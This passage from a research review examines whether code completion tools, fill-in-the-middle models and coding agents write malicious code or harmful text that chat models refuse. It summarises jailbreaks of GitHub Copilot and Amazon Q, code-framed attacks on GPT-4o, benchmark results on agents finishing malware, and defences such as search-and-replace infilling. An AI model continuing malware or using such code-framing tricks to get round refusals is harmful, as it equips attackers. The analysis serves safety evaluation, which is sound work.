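| CodeLlama-13B | 78.75% | 18.63% | 7% | −11.6 ± 9.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 23.75% | 8.82% | 0% | −8.8 ± 5.5 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 6.25% | 3.92% | 1% | −2.9 ± 4.2 |
| Mpt-7B | 75.00% | 36.27% | 38% | +1.7 ± 13.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.25% | 1.96% | 6% | +4.0 ± 5.4 |
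| Llama-3-8B | 76.25% | 28.43% | 35% | +6.6 ± 12.8 |

Seven of the 11 models refuse less often when asked to finish malicious code than to write it, by more than the margin of error, and none refuses more often by that much. CodeLlama's drop is the least certain of the seven, because one of 11 comparisons may exceed the margin by chance. The formula for the margin is also only approximate for models that refused almost no requests.

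We can learn little from Tulu and Vicuna, because they rarely refused even explicit requests. Llama-3-8B and Mpt-7B are also exceptions, but they refused about three quarters of the explicit requests. They refused to complete unfinished programs about as often as they refused descriptions without keywords. For these two models, the missing keywords may explain most of the drop in refusals from explicit requests to completion.

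Models that seldom refuse anything also shrink the average gap. Without Zephyr, Tulu and Vicuna, the average refusal rate is 78% for explicit requests, 37% for keyword-free requests and 20% for completion. The completion rate is then 58 points below the rate for explicit requests, instead of 45, and 17 points below the rate for keyword-free requests, instead of 13.

These margins cover only chance variation in which prompts ended up in each set and how a model answered them, not mistakes by the judge or systematic differences between the programs in the two sets.

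### Any completion counts as harmful

For completion prompts, the researchers told GPT-4 to label any completed code as harmful, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves, because those lines could complete a malicious program.

This rule makes sense because someone who wants working malware gets it whether the missing lines are an attack routine or an ordinary loop, and a judge who saw only the added lines would miss that. But the rule also counts against the model harm that was mostly in the file already. A user may be able to fill a gap of three or four lines in a minute without the model, and the researchers did not run the finished programs to see whether they worked. For completion, a "harmful" label therefore shows little more than that the model did not refuse.

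The rule may also exaggerate how much less often models refuse to finish malicious code than to write it. For written requests, the instructions told GPT-4 to count a response as a refusal if the model declined the harmful part and offered only benign code. For completion prompts, they mentioned only a refusal to respond. A model that filled the gap with a safe substitute could therefore be scored as harmful, although similar caution in response to a written request would have counted as a refusal.

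A later test suggests that the labelling rule is not the whole explanation. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave openly malicious RMCBench prompts to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average attack success rate was 49.37% when models were asked to write the code, 75.39% when asked to complete a function and 96.20% when asked to complete a smaller block. The order was the same for every model. When the researchers counted only responses whose code matched the malicious purpose of the request, the averages fell to 42.62%, 64.28% and 74.77%, but models still produced harmful code more often when finishing a program than when writing one.

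The difference between functions and blocks also fits the idea that refusals depend on how much is left to write. The model refused more often when it had to supply a whole function, which is close to writing from a description, than when it had to fill a smaller gap. But the function and block prompts used different programs, and there were only 36 function prompts.

### Newer models

*Smoke and Mirrors* repeated the comparison, testing models on both writing and finishing malicious code, but the newest models it tested date from 2024. Other studies have reused parts of RMCBench for different purposes. In 2026, for example, Tian et al. ran 178 of its tasks on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to test a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

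*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 80 explicit written requests in plain chat. Attack success ranged from 10% for OpenAI's o1 to 53.75% for Llama-3.1-70B, so some newer models still wrote malicious code when asked for it openly. Llama-3-8B, which was tested in both studies, had a rate of 35% here and 23.75% in the original. The studies used different judges, and the difference could also be chance, so small changes between studies are weak evidence that models have become safer or less safe. Saha and colleagues gave the completion files to coding agents rather than chat models, and still counted any completion as harmful.

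More recent chat models can refuse because of code they are given. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked to make disguised code readable again. Each model refused in all three runs when the code contained readable functions with the logic of malware. The task adds no new function to a program, so a model that refuses it might also refuse to complete malicious code. But six runs are very few, and prompts framed around security triggered refusals even without any malware. When the malicious code was disguised, the model treated the task as a forensic investigation and decoded the malware in full.

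## What have tests of inline suggestion tools found?

RMCBench tested completion inside chat messages rather than in an editor. The main published test of inline suggestion tools is by Cheng and colleagues, published in the April 2025 proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. With their most effective methods, they obtained harmful output from GitHub Copilot in 99.4% of attempts and from Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, in 46.3%. But they asked the tools for harmful text rather than malicious code, and GitHub has since replaced the model behind Copilot's suggestions at least twice.

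### The 2024 experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested version 1.211.0 of Copilot and version 1.12.0 of Amazon Q, along with three general-purpose GPT models, including GPT-4o. They used 80 queries meant to elicit illegal, hateful, pornographic or otherwise harmful text. They presented the queries as code, ran five trials and had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful.

Repeated trials average out the randomness in a model's output, but they don't add new queries. If we count only 80 observations per tool, the gap between Copilot and Amazon Q is 53.1 points, with a margin of error of 11.1 under the formula used for the RMCBench comparisons, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The two tools differ in their models, the prompts they build and their filters, and a single success rate for each tool can't show which of these differences contributed to the gap.

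### What a low success rate can hide

The inputs contained a cue that pushed the tools towards answering the query. When the researchers removed the cue, the success rates for the two tools fell to 7.5% and 5%, drops far larger than chance would produce. The tools mostly returned ordinary code, as completion tools normally do, rather than refusing more often.

A harmful answer requires the tool to attempt an answer at all, and then requires that no refusal or filter stops it:

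P(harmful answer) = P(attempt) × P(not stopped | attempt)

Suppose one tool has no safeguards but attempts an answer only 8% of the time, while another always attempts an answer and its safeguards stop 92% of them. Both have a success rate of 8%. A researcher who saw only that figure might call both fairly safe, although the first has no protection against anyone who finds a way to make it answer.

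In the formula, the success rate is the probability that the tool attempts an answer multiplied by the probability that its safeguards let the answer through. Copilot's success rate with the cue was 99.4%, so both probabilities must have been at least that high, and refusals and filters stopped no more than 0.6% of the answers that Copilot attempted. Amazon Q's 46.3% is harder to interpret, because its safeguards could have stopped anywhere from none of its attempts (if it attempted an answer only 46.3% of the time) to 53.7% of them (if it always attempted one).

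Testing Amazon Q on harmless questions in the same code form would help settle this, because the share it answered would estimate how often it attempts an answer. If it answered a much smaller share of harmful queries, that would suggest a working safeguard.

### From harmful text to malicious code

GitHub describes inline suggestions as a feature for writing code and code-related output, and lists natural language as outside their purpose, so hate speech and pornography are unusual things to request from it. The 99.4% figure shows that people could make Copilot produce text it was not meant to write, but doesn't measure how often Copilot would continue ransomware.

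Malicious code could be easier to obtain, because a user would not have to divert the tool from its usual task. Cheng and colleagues needed a cue because the tools tended to continue with ordinary code, but in a half-written malicious program the natural next lines are part of the malware. When GitHub trained a custom completion model, it rewarded suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Its definition of relevance includes respect for the file's intent, so the reward would favour continuing a malicious file. GitHub's account of the process does not mention refusal training, though GitHub may do some.

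Vendors may also protect against malicious code better than against offensive prose, since customers use the tools to write code. The 80 queries don't show whether they do. A direct test would be to open unfinished malicious programs, similar to those in RMCBench, in the editor and record what the tool suggests.

The closest thing to such a test is a demonstration by Apex, a security company. Nelson reports in *New Jailbreaks Allow Users to Manipulate GitHub Copilot* that Apex's researchers requested a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, from inside a code file. Copilot's first suggestion was a refusal in words, which the researchers then found a way around. So at least one version of the inline tool could decline a request for malicious code, even though source files don't normally contain refusals. However, the request included a plain-language statement of its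 purpose, which an unfinished program often lacks. Apex's example also doesn't show how often Copilot refused.

### GPT-4o in code and in chat

Cheng and colleagues also compared code with chat on the general-purpose models. A well-known chat jailbreak had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o, but some of the same harmful queries succeeded when the researchers presented them as code. They concluded that modern language models have a safety problem with code that extends beyond completion tools.

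The two conditions differed in method as well as form, which makes their results harder to compare. The chat jailbreak was already well known, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o against it, while the code-based methods were new. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how well known each attack was. RMCBench lends this explanation some support, because models in that test refused more often with well-known jailbreak templates than without them.

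A cleaner experiment would send the same request to the same model, once in words and once as code, with no other technique in either version. Researchers could then attribute a difference in refusals to the form of the request. To measure the effect of the interface, they would also need to send identical code through the chat panel and the inline tool, and to know that the same model served both. Commercial products often use different models for the two.

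The GPT-4o result supports the narrower conclusion that resistance to a familiar chat jailbreak is poor evidence that a model will resist harmful requests in code. It also suggests that weak filters in completion products are only part of the problem, because GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, failed outside any such product. This fits the idea that safety training covers code less well than ordinary language.

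### Filters on a time limit

Copilot ran security checks on the model's input and output, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the weakness of the output checks to the time limit on suggestions. Fast checks, such as comparing text with a list of banned words, suit a tight limit. But a word list can miss harmful text that avoids the listed words, and it would be even less useful against malicious code, which may consist entirely of ordinary programming terms.

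Speed can't be the whole explanation, however. Copilot and Amazon Q both have to respond while a developer types, yet the attack success rates for the two tools were 53 percentage points apart. Amazon Q may have had better safeguards, or it may have attempted fewer answers.

The study's other experiment also casts doubt on Copilot's output checks at the time. Cheng and colleagues extracted personal data from Copilot, including 54 real email addresses and 314 physical addresses associated with GitHub usernames. Blocking personal data requires a different filter from blocking hate speech, but that filter would have to run in the same short interval.

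GitHub has described checks that run before a prompt reaches the model and look for vulgar language, questions unrelated to programming and attempts to make the model reveal how it works. It is unclear whether these checks apply to inline suggestions or only to chat.

### The models behind the suggestions now

The model that Cheng and colleagues tested was probably already being retired when the AAAI proceedings came out on 11 April 2025. GitHub announced a new completion model on 27 March in *GPT-4o Copilot* (2025) and retired the previous one, copilot-codex, over the following days. Cheng and colleagues call the engine they tested a fine-tuned version of Codex, while GitHub says that copilot-codex was based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the shared name "Codex" suggests that they are the same model.

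| Period | Copilot's main completion model | What GitHub has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Until spring 2025 | copilot-codex | Based on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| From March 2025 | GPT-4o Copilot | Based on GPT-4o mini, with further training on more than 275,000 public code repositories |
| From August 2025 | GPT-4.1 Copilot | Builds on GPT-4.1, with further training data and reinforcement learning |
| After June 2026 | Unclear | Fine-tuned for the task, but not named |

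GitHub's *New GPT-4o Copilot code completion model available now in public preview* (2025) describes GPT-4o Copilot's training, and GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) describes the move to that model's successor.

GitHub withdrew GPT-4.1 from every part of Copilot, including code completions, on 1 June 2026 and suggested GPT-5.5 instead (*GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026). It is unclear from the notice whether GitHub also withdrew GPT-4.1 Copilot, a specialised version of the model. An earlier version of GitHub's documentation page on code suggestions listed GPT-4.1 Copilot as the inline model, but a later version doesn't name a model.

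GitHub says that Business and Enterprise customers get inline suggestions from models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Free and Student users get them from models hosted by the company Fireworks AI. A researcher with a free account may therefore be testing a different system from the one a large company uses.

GitHub trained a separate model for next edit suggestions because large general models were too slow and small ones gave poor suggestions. GitHub released major updates in April, May and November of the feature's first year, and it trains dozens of candidate models a month. Researchers would learn little about next edit suggestions from a test of ordinary completions, and the results of testing either could soon be out of date.

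The program that Cheng and colleagues installed has also changed. VS Code (2025) announced in November that inline suggestions would move into the chat extension and that the separate Copilot extension would disappear by early 2026. Chat and inline suggestions can still use different models within the same extension.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is also phasing out Amazon Q's editor plugins. It stopped accepting new signups on 15 May 2026 and will end support on 30 April 2027. The replacement, Kiro, also offers inline suggestions, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*. A retest of Amazon Q would therefore soon cover an unsupported product.

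Copilot's rivals also have specialised models, including Mellum from JetBrains and Tab from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor reported that Tab ran on every user action and handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company uses records of which suggestions people accept to train new versions, which it releases frequently throughout the day. One version from September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

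This way of training makes safety tests difficult to repeat, because two trials on the same day may reach different models. It also does little to discourage the model from continuing malicious code, because someone writing malware will presumably accept helpful suggestions, and the training rewards accepted suggestions. Cursor may correct for this with other training or filters.

### No published retest

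No published study appears to have repeated Cheng and colleagues' measurements on current inline suggestions, in Copilot or any of these rivals. Later researchers have put the same queries to open models, but those tests did not include the commercial products or their filters. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested Copilot with much newer models, but used its chat agent.

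The 99.4% figure therefore can't be taken as Copilot's current failure rate, but there is also no good public evidence that the problem has gone away. GitHub builds its newer completion models from stronger general models, which may have had more safety training, and then trains them further to fill gaps in code. Studies of chat models have found that further training on harmless material can weaken refusals, especially when the chat template is missing. Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured whether the safety training or the later training has the larger effect in these products.

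According to its application card, GitHub runs safety tests on inline suggestions, including jailbreaks, and its staff test a model with adversarial inputs whenever the base model or the training data changes significantly. They compare the results with those of the model already in use and manually review any that are worse. This can catch a new model that is less safe than the old one, but it would miss a weakness that both share. The card gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large any remaining weakness is.

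### How GitHub classifies reports

GitHub's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws, covers several Copilot products but excludes the content of suggestions. GitHub invites people to email it about vulnerable patterns in suggested code, but doesn't offer a reward. That invitation concerns accidental flaws, and the programme's rules do not mention suggestions that continue deliberately malicious code.

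Several other GitHub rules could apply to a report of a harmful suggestion. GitHub rejects reports about chat conversations unrelated to programming, a category that would include most of the queries Cheng and colleagues used. It also rejects reports that only show untrusted content influencing Copilot's output, unless the researcher can demonstrate a concrete security impact, such as access to another customer's data. If a user accepts a change that Copilot proposed, GitHub attributes the outcome to the user's decision.

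GitHub's bug bounty programme does not cover inline suggestions in VS Code. Microsoft owns and maintains them, and GitHub directs vulnerability reports about them to Microsoft's own bounty programme.

GitHub reasoned similarly about Apex's findings. Apex considered the harmful output a vulnerability, but Nelson reports that GitHub called it "off-topic chat responses". GitHub added that it was continuing to improve its measures against harmful and offensive output.

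This is defensible for a bug bounty, which exists to find ways of breaking into systems or reaching other people's data. A user who gets Copilot to write something harmful has done neither. But writing a keylogger is a programming task, so "off-topic" is a poor description of a suggestion that helps with it. The classification also means that GitHub doesn't pay researchers to test whether inline suggestions continue malicious code, which may be one reason so few have published results.

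## What happens in fill-in-the-middle mode with no chat format at all?

Code completion models reached developers before ChatGPT did, and early tests of their malicious use found that the models were limited by their ability rather than by refusals. The main recent evidence is a January 2026 experiment in which base models given fill-in-the-middle (FIM) prompts produced harmful output for at least 95% of the test queries. Instruct models from the same families, completing code inside a chat message, did so for at most 20%. The experiment changed both the model and the format, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

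### Early completion models

OpenAI examined how people might misuse its Codex models in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Codex was a version of GPT further trained on code from GitHub. It continued whatever it received, often the start of a function and a comment describing its purpose. OpenAI found that Codex was bad at writing complete malicious programs but could write parts of them. For example, it struggled with code for injection attacks but easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory. OpenAI concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

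The measures they proposed against misuse mostly work outside the model: reviewing users, restricting what they may do, monitoring them and limiting how fast they can send requests. In a discussion of biased completions, they also mention training a model not to respond, but only as possible future work.

Another of their experiments suggests why a completion model would continue malicious code. When the researchers placed functions with subtle bugs before a new task, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after correct functions, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The effect was stronger in larger models. Codex was matching the file it was given, and a model that does this would presumably match a malicious file too. The researchers saw something similar with package names. Codex rarely suggested malicious packages overall, but when a developer had typed the start of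 a misspelled name that an attacker had once registered, Codex completed it.

Two years later, *GPThreats-3* by Botacin tested whether GPT-3 could write malware, mainly in what OpenAI then called completion mode. When asked simply for malware, GPT-3 tended to write prose about it. When the prompt specified a programming language, it produced fragments that did very little. It did much better when asked for ten small components, each described separately. In 100 attempts at each component, between 10% and 90% of the results worked, depending on the component, and different combinations of them gave 4,820 working variants of one program. Botacin attributes the failures to limited ability and reports no refusals.

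Those limits are long out of date. Current models can write far longer programs, so a completion model's tendency to continue malicious code matters more than it did in 2021.

### Completing code by restating it first

A company that wants its completion model to refuse could use an instruct model, but standard FIM leaves out the chat template. *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang et al.) proposes Search-and-Replace Infilling (SRI), a format that keeps the template.

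The editor puts a marker at the cursor and sends the code in a chat message. The model first copies out the passage around the marker, then writes the passage again with the new code in place. For the averaging function used as an example earlier, the reply would look roughly like this:

```
SEARCH
    total = [marker]
    return total / len(numbers)
REPLACE
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
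```

The editor finds the first passage in the file and replaces it with the second. Copying the passage makes the model locate the right place before it changes anything. It also avoids line numbers, which the usual diff formats rely on and language models often get wrong.

Because the model rewrites the surrounding lines, it can also correct them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by damaging lines near the gap. With SRI, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder reproduced the correct code exactly in 14.0% of cases, and the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 did so in 24.5%. The base versions scored zero with FIM, which can only insert code and so cannot repair existing lines.

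The model now writes an ordinary chat reply from its first word, which matters for safety because it can decline in a sentence instead of starting the first block. The editor can then show no suggestion.

### Harmful output in the two formats

Zhang and colleagues compared the formats using the 80 queries that Cheng and colleagues wrote for their Copilot experiment. Each query appears inside code in two versions, fairly direct in Level 1 and more disguised in Level 2. The table gives attack success rates.

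| Model and format | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder base, FIM | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder instruct, SRI | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 base, FIM | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 instruct, SRI | 5.5% | 7.1% |

The rates fall by 78 to 93 percentage points. If we count 80 observations for each rate, the margins of error on these drops are 6 to 9 points, so chance can't explain them. The instruct models did slightly worse at Level 2 than at Level 1, but those differences are small enough to be chance. Qwen's rise from 13.8% to 20.0% is a change from 11 queries to 16.

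As with the inline tools, a low attack success rate does not always mean that a model refused, and Zhang and colleagues do not report refusals separately. Some of the drop could reflect harmless code or mistakes in the SRI format, although a drop this large probably includes many refusals.

SRI also allows a safety instruction in the chat message, whereas a standard FIM prompt has no place for one. Zhang and colleagues report that adding this instruction can reduce the attack success rate to nearly zero.

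### Two of four combinations

This experiment involves two kinds of model weights, base and instruct, and two kinds of format. Zhang and colleagues tested two of the four possible combinations. Each filled cell below gives the range of attack success rates across both model families and both levels.

| | FIM prompt, no chat template | Chat message with SRI |
|---|---|---|
| **Base weights** | 95.4% to 100.0% | Not tested |
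| **Instruct weights** | Not tested | 5.5% to 20.0% |

The comparison runs diagonally, so training and format change at the same time. If R is the attack success rate, the total drop can be split into two parts:

R(base, FIM) − R(instruct, SRI) = [R(base, FIM) − R(instruct, FIM)] + [R(instruct, FIM) − R(instruct, SRI)]

The first bracket is the effect of instruct training when the format stays the same, and the second is the effect of the format on an instruct model. Both contain R(instruct, FIM), which this experiment did not measure.

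For Qwen at Level 1, the total drop is 86.2 points. If the instruct model had a 90% success rate with FIM, training would account for 10 of those points and the format for 76.2. If the rate were 20%, training would account for 80 points and the format for 6.2.

In the first of these two cases, a company that switched to an instruct model would achieve little unless it also changed the format. In the second, it could make completion much safer by switching models, even if it kept FIM.

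The explanations for weak refusals lead to different predictions about the missing results. If base models fail only because they have had no refusal training, the instruct model should usually refuse even with FIM. If refusals depend on the chat template or on the first words of a reply, it should often fail to refuse. Under all three explanations, a base model should still produce harmful output with SRI, because it has no refusal training for the chat format to trigger.

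The instruct model might also fall somewhere in between, since Budathoki and colleagues found that removing the template made harmful responses more common but far from universal. However, they tested requests written as ordinary sentences, and the models wrote their answers from the beginning instead of filling a gap in existing code.

The untested combination of base weights and SRI would also be a useful control. It looks feasible, because Zhang and colleagues measured how well a base model predicted missing code with different prompts, including SRI. If the attack success rate stayed near 100%, the instruct models' protection could not come from the SRI format alone.

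### Instruct models that accept FIM prompts

To test an instruct model with FIM, researchers need one that still handles the sentinel tokens. Some recent models appear suitable. Qwen's guide to Qwen3-Coder lists fill-in-the-middle use under the chat heading, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepts both FIM prompts and chat messages. No published test appears to measure how often such models refuse, or continue malicious code, when given a FIM prompt.

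A fair test would have to separate safety from ability. *Bridging Developer Instructions and Code Completion Through Instruction-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Paradigm* (2025) cites several studies in which instruction training made code models worse at FIM. It attributes the decline to training on complete, assistant-style answers, which are poor examples of how to fill in a few missing lines. An instruct model might therefore produce little harmful code with FIM because it fills gaps badly. Giving the same model harmless gaps to fill would test for this.

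Several of Zhang's co-authors work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and their summary of the study criticises FIM for its reliance on "unaligned, insecure Base models". They were promoting an alternative, so they had a reason to stress the weakness, but their own company's base model did fail on every Level 1 query. We can't infer from their statement how a newer instruct model such as Qwen3-Coder behaves when used for FIM.

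OpenAI warned in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that its tests of biased output used unfiltered research models, and that a product with output filters or further training might behave differently. The same caution applies to the base models in the SRI experiment, which were tested outside any product.

### The Copilot figures and the missing malware

Zhang and colleagues also list GitHub Copilot in their safety results, with success rates of 98.8% at Level 1 and 99.4% at Level 2. These rates do not match the original experiment.

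| Copilot results | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As listed by Zhang and colleagues | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Original test, in Python | 99.4% | 41.3% |
| Original test, in Go | 98.8% | 50.6% |

The two later figures are identical to the original Level 1 results for Go and Python. Zhang and colleagues probably took both numbers from Level 1 and presented the second as a Level 2 result. This makes Copilot look much worse at Level 2 than it was, but does not affect their figures for Qwen and DeepSeek.

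The correct figure doesn't show that Copilot had good safeguards at Level 2, either. Cheng and colleagues suggest that less capable models had trouble following the more complicated code. GPT-3.5's success rate also fell, from 68.3% at Level 1 to 33.8% at Level 2, while the stronger GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.5% to 41.3%. The base models that Zhang and colleagues tested had no training to refuse the disguised queries and may have been capable enough to follow them.

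A larger limitation is that the queries asked for harmful text, not malicious code. This may make little difference for base models, which have no refusal training for either, but it could matter a great deal for instruct models. The chat models in RMCBench rarely refused to finish malicious programs, and SRI also puts unfinished code into a chat message. However, the RMCBench models were older, and the two tests counted harm differently.

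The harmful queries also state their purpose, which an unfinished malicious program may not do, so the success rates of 5.5% to 20.0% may be too optimistic for malicious code.

### Completion quality

A safer format is only useful if developers still get good suggestions. Zhang and colleagues tested completion quality on five benchmarks. Three count how often a model reproduces the missing code exactly. The other two, ExecRepoBench and SAFIM, mainly check whether the finished program passes its tests. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. SRI-Coder is a version they trained to use SRI.

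| Benchmark | Base, FIM | Instruct, task in words | Instruct, SRI | SRI-Coder, SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 57.1% | 23.4% | 44.4% | 57.6% |
| RepoEval | 51.6% | 31.1% | 44.8% | 54.4% |
| CrossCodeLongEval | 36.8% | 20.4% | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| ExecRepoBench | 25.7% | 43.6% | 46.0% | 61.6% |
| SAFIM, average | 70.0% | 38.5% | 54.4% | 69.9% |

SRI improved the ordinary instruct model on every benchmark without further training, but that model still did worse than the base model with FIM on four of the five. SRI-Coder beat the base model on four benchmarks and effectively tied with it on SAFIM, where it was 0.1 points behind, although Zhang and colleagues say it beat the base model on all five.

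SRI-Coder averaged 56.1% across the five benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for the base model. Nearly all of that lead comes from ExecRepoBench. On the other four, SRI-Coder was ahead by less than one point on average. Even the instruct model given instructions in words beat the base model on ExecRepoBench, so SRI can't be the only reason for the large difference there.

The format seems to matter because SRI resembles text in the models' training data. Public code repositories contain many records of changes, with old lines followed by new ones. To test this idea, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. The base model's average perplexity on the correct missing code was 3.89 after an SRI prompt and between 4.98 and 6.15 after prompts that explained the task in words.

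The format did not help every model. Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 57.5% to 60.8% on CrossCodeEval, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 43.8% to 6.8%. Gemini models often miscopied the original passage or left out the marker, so the software could not place the new code.

### Safety and quality came from different models

The low attack success rates were measured on ordinary instruct models, but the evidence that SRI can match FIM comes from SRI-Coder. Zhang and colleagues report no attack success rate for SRI-Coder, and we can't assume that it refuses what the instruct model refuses.

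SRI-Coder was trained from the base model rather than the instruct model, on about 80,000 examples: 20,000 of SRI, 60,000 of general coding instructions and only 100 concerned with safety. This made the comparison of formats cleaner, because the instruct model might already have seen similar editing tasks. But it also meant that SRI-Coder didn't inherit the instruct model's refusal training. The 100 safety examples might teach it some refusals, but only a test could show how well they work.

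For Qwen2.5-Coder, the experiment doesn't show that one model can be both as safe as the instruct version and as good at completion as the base version. DeepSeek-V3 comes closer. Its chat version, using SRI with no extra training, scored 56.1% on CrossCodeEval and 73.7% on SAFIM, while the base version using FIM scored 61.9% and 79.6%. A company might accept that loss in exchange for far fewer harmful completions.

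Zhang and colleagues also applied SRI to the Qwen3-Coder series. The largest model scored 62.9% on CrossCodeEval with SRI, slightly above the DeepSeek-V3 base model with FIM. That model would be a good candidate for a safety test, but their comparison with Cheng's queries includes no result for it.

### Speed and model size

Zhang and colleagues found that SRI took almost the same time as FIM for models of the same size, even though SRI has to write the surrounding lines twice. They measured the average time, in minutes, to run the benchmarks on two A100 graphics processors. Those averages don't show how often SRI would miss an editor's time limit, and the researchers had not yet tried SRI in a working editor or collected feedback from developers.

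Size may be a bigger obstacle. The next table compares base models using FIM with SRI-Coder models of the same size on SAFIM.

| Parameters | Base, FIM | SRI-Coder, SRI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 35.0% | 25.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 50.3% | 46.4% |
| 3 billion | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| 7 billion | 61.2% | 57.0% |
| 14 billion | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 69.9% |

The smallest model lost almost ten points. Zhang and colleagues think that small models handle the structure of SRI poorly, and they suggest training them to imitate larger ones. But SRI-Coder beat the base model at every size on ExecRepoBench, so the result depends partly on the test.

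Model size matters because many inline suggestion products use small models. A small model would also need to refuse reliably, and this experiment did not test refusals in any model smaller than the ordinary instruct models. Companies could run SRI on a larger model instead, but each suggestion would cost more and might take longer.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models can fill gaps without sentinel tokens. They start with a response full of blanks and fill it in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) found that fixed text in the middle of a response could weaken refusals more than fixed text at the start. The model often recovered from a compliant opening, but it could abandon a refusal to make the response fit the later text. Because ordinary refusal training is often shallow, *A2D* (2025) proposes safety training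 that works at any step and in whatever order the blanks are filled. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues found that signs of refusal were concentrated in the early steps and near the start of the response. They changed the generation process to fix persistent signs of refusal early, which lowered attack success in LLaDA and Dream while largely preserving their usefulness. In code completion, the model must also fit the fixed lines after the cursor, so those lines might weaken refusals in the same way, but the experiment with fixed text used harmful questions rather than unfinished programs.

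## Do coding agents write into files what they refuse in chat?

Coding agents sometimes write into files what they refuse in chat, but the file alone may not be the cause. In tests of models from 2024 and 2025, agents often complied more when their working folder already contained unfinished malicious code. In a 2026 test of newer models, moving a harmful request from chat into a file or a code edit made no difference, but the models stopped refusing altogether in a development session of several turns.

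### Three workspaces

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark called JAWS-Bench to test agents with different amounts of malicious code in the workspace, the folder of files an agent can read and change. Some tasks started with an empty workspace and one of RMCBench's 182 explicit or keyword-free requests. Others asked the agent to finish one of RMCBench's 100 incomplete malicious programs. The rest used 180 malicious multi-file projects, each missing the body of one function.

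The researchers ran the models inside OpenHands, open-source software that lets a language model edit files and run commands. Each agent worked without human help for up to 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful, and another agent tried to run the harmful code. The table shows averages for the six models with results in all three workspaces.

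| Workspace | Task | Compliance | Harmful code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Write a program from a request | 56.2% | 28.1% |
| One file | Fill a gap in a malicious program | 77.7% | 4.3% |
| Repository | Write the missing function in a malicious project | 84.0% | 31.3% |

Saha and colleagues give slightly different averages for the empty workspace, 60.5% and 27.2%, because they include a seventh model, Llama-3-8B.

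Compliance rose as the workspace contained more malicious code, but as in RMCBench, the size of the increase depends on which type of request is used for comparison. The next table gives each model's compliance rates for the two types separately.

| Model | Explicit request | Keyword-free request | One file | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 51.0% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| o1 | 18.8% | 29.4% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
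| Qwen3-235B | 28.8% | 72.5% | 98.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.8% | 92.2% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Mistral Large | 60.0% | 94.1% | 57.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.5% | 86.3% | 56.0% | 85.0% |
| Average | 41.5% | 70.9% | 77.7% | 84.0% |

On average, agents complied with the single-file tasks 36 percentage points more often than with explicit requests, but only 7 points more often than with keyword-free ones. GPT-4.1, o1 and Qwen3 complied 25 to 47 points more often with a malicious file than with a keyword-free request, far more than chance would explain. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B complied more often with the keyword-free requests.

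Those two models probably did not become more cautious. Under the judge's instructions, an unfilled gap counted as a refusal, so an agent that tried to edit the file and failed could be scored as refusing. In about half of the single-file runs, at least one edit failed because the editing tool made no replacement, and in about 11% the problem lasted until the end. Saha and colleagues attribute the weaker models' lower rates to such failures. The compliance rates for unfinished code therefore understate how willing the agents were to help.

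The repository results partly address a weakness in RMCBench, which never gave a model the same program both as a description and as unfinished code. Saha and colleagues had an uncensored model turn the 182 written requests into whole projects. Of these projects, 180 passed the team's checks, so the requests and projects cover nearly the same malicious purposes. GPT-4.1 complied with 15% of the explicit requests, 51% of the keyword-free ones, and 96.7% of the projects.

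The comparison is still imperfect because an agent in an empty workspace has to write the whole program, while an agent in a repository adds one function to a program that is already mostly malicious. The judge also counted any completion as harmful, as in RMCBench.

Automated analysis could detect that these projects were malicious. The researchers kept a project only if VirusTotal's AI-based code analysis had identified malicious code in it and they confirmed this in their own review. An agent that completed one may not have looked for signs of harm, or may have noticed them and continued anyway.

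The rate of working code followed a different pattern from the rate of compliance. Harmful code that ran came from 4.3% of the single-file tasks and 31.3% of the repository tasks. Saha and colleagues suggest that the agent can see how the pieces fit together in a fuller project. The projects may also have been easier to run because a language model wrote them after the researchers asked for deployable code with the usual files for building and running it, while the single files came from malware on GitHub.

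### The same model with and without an agent

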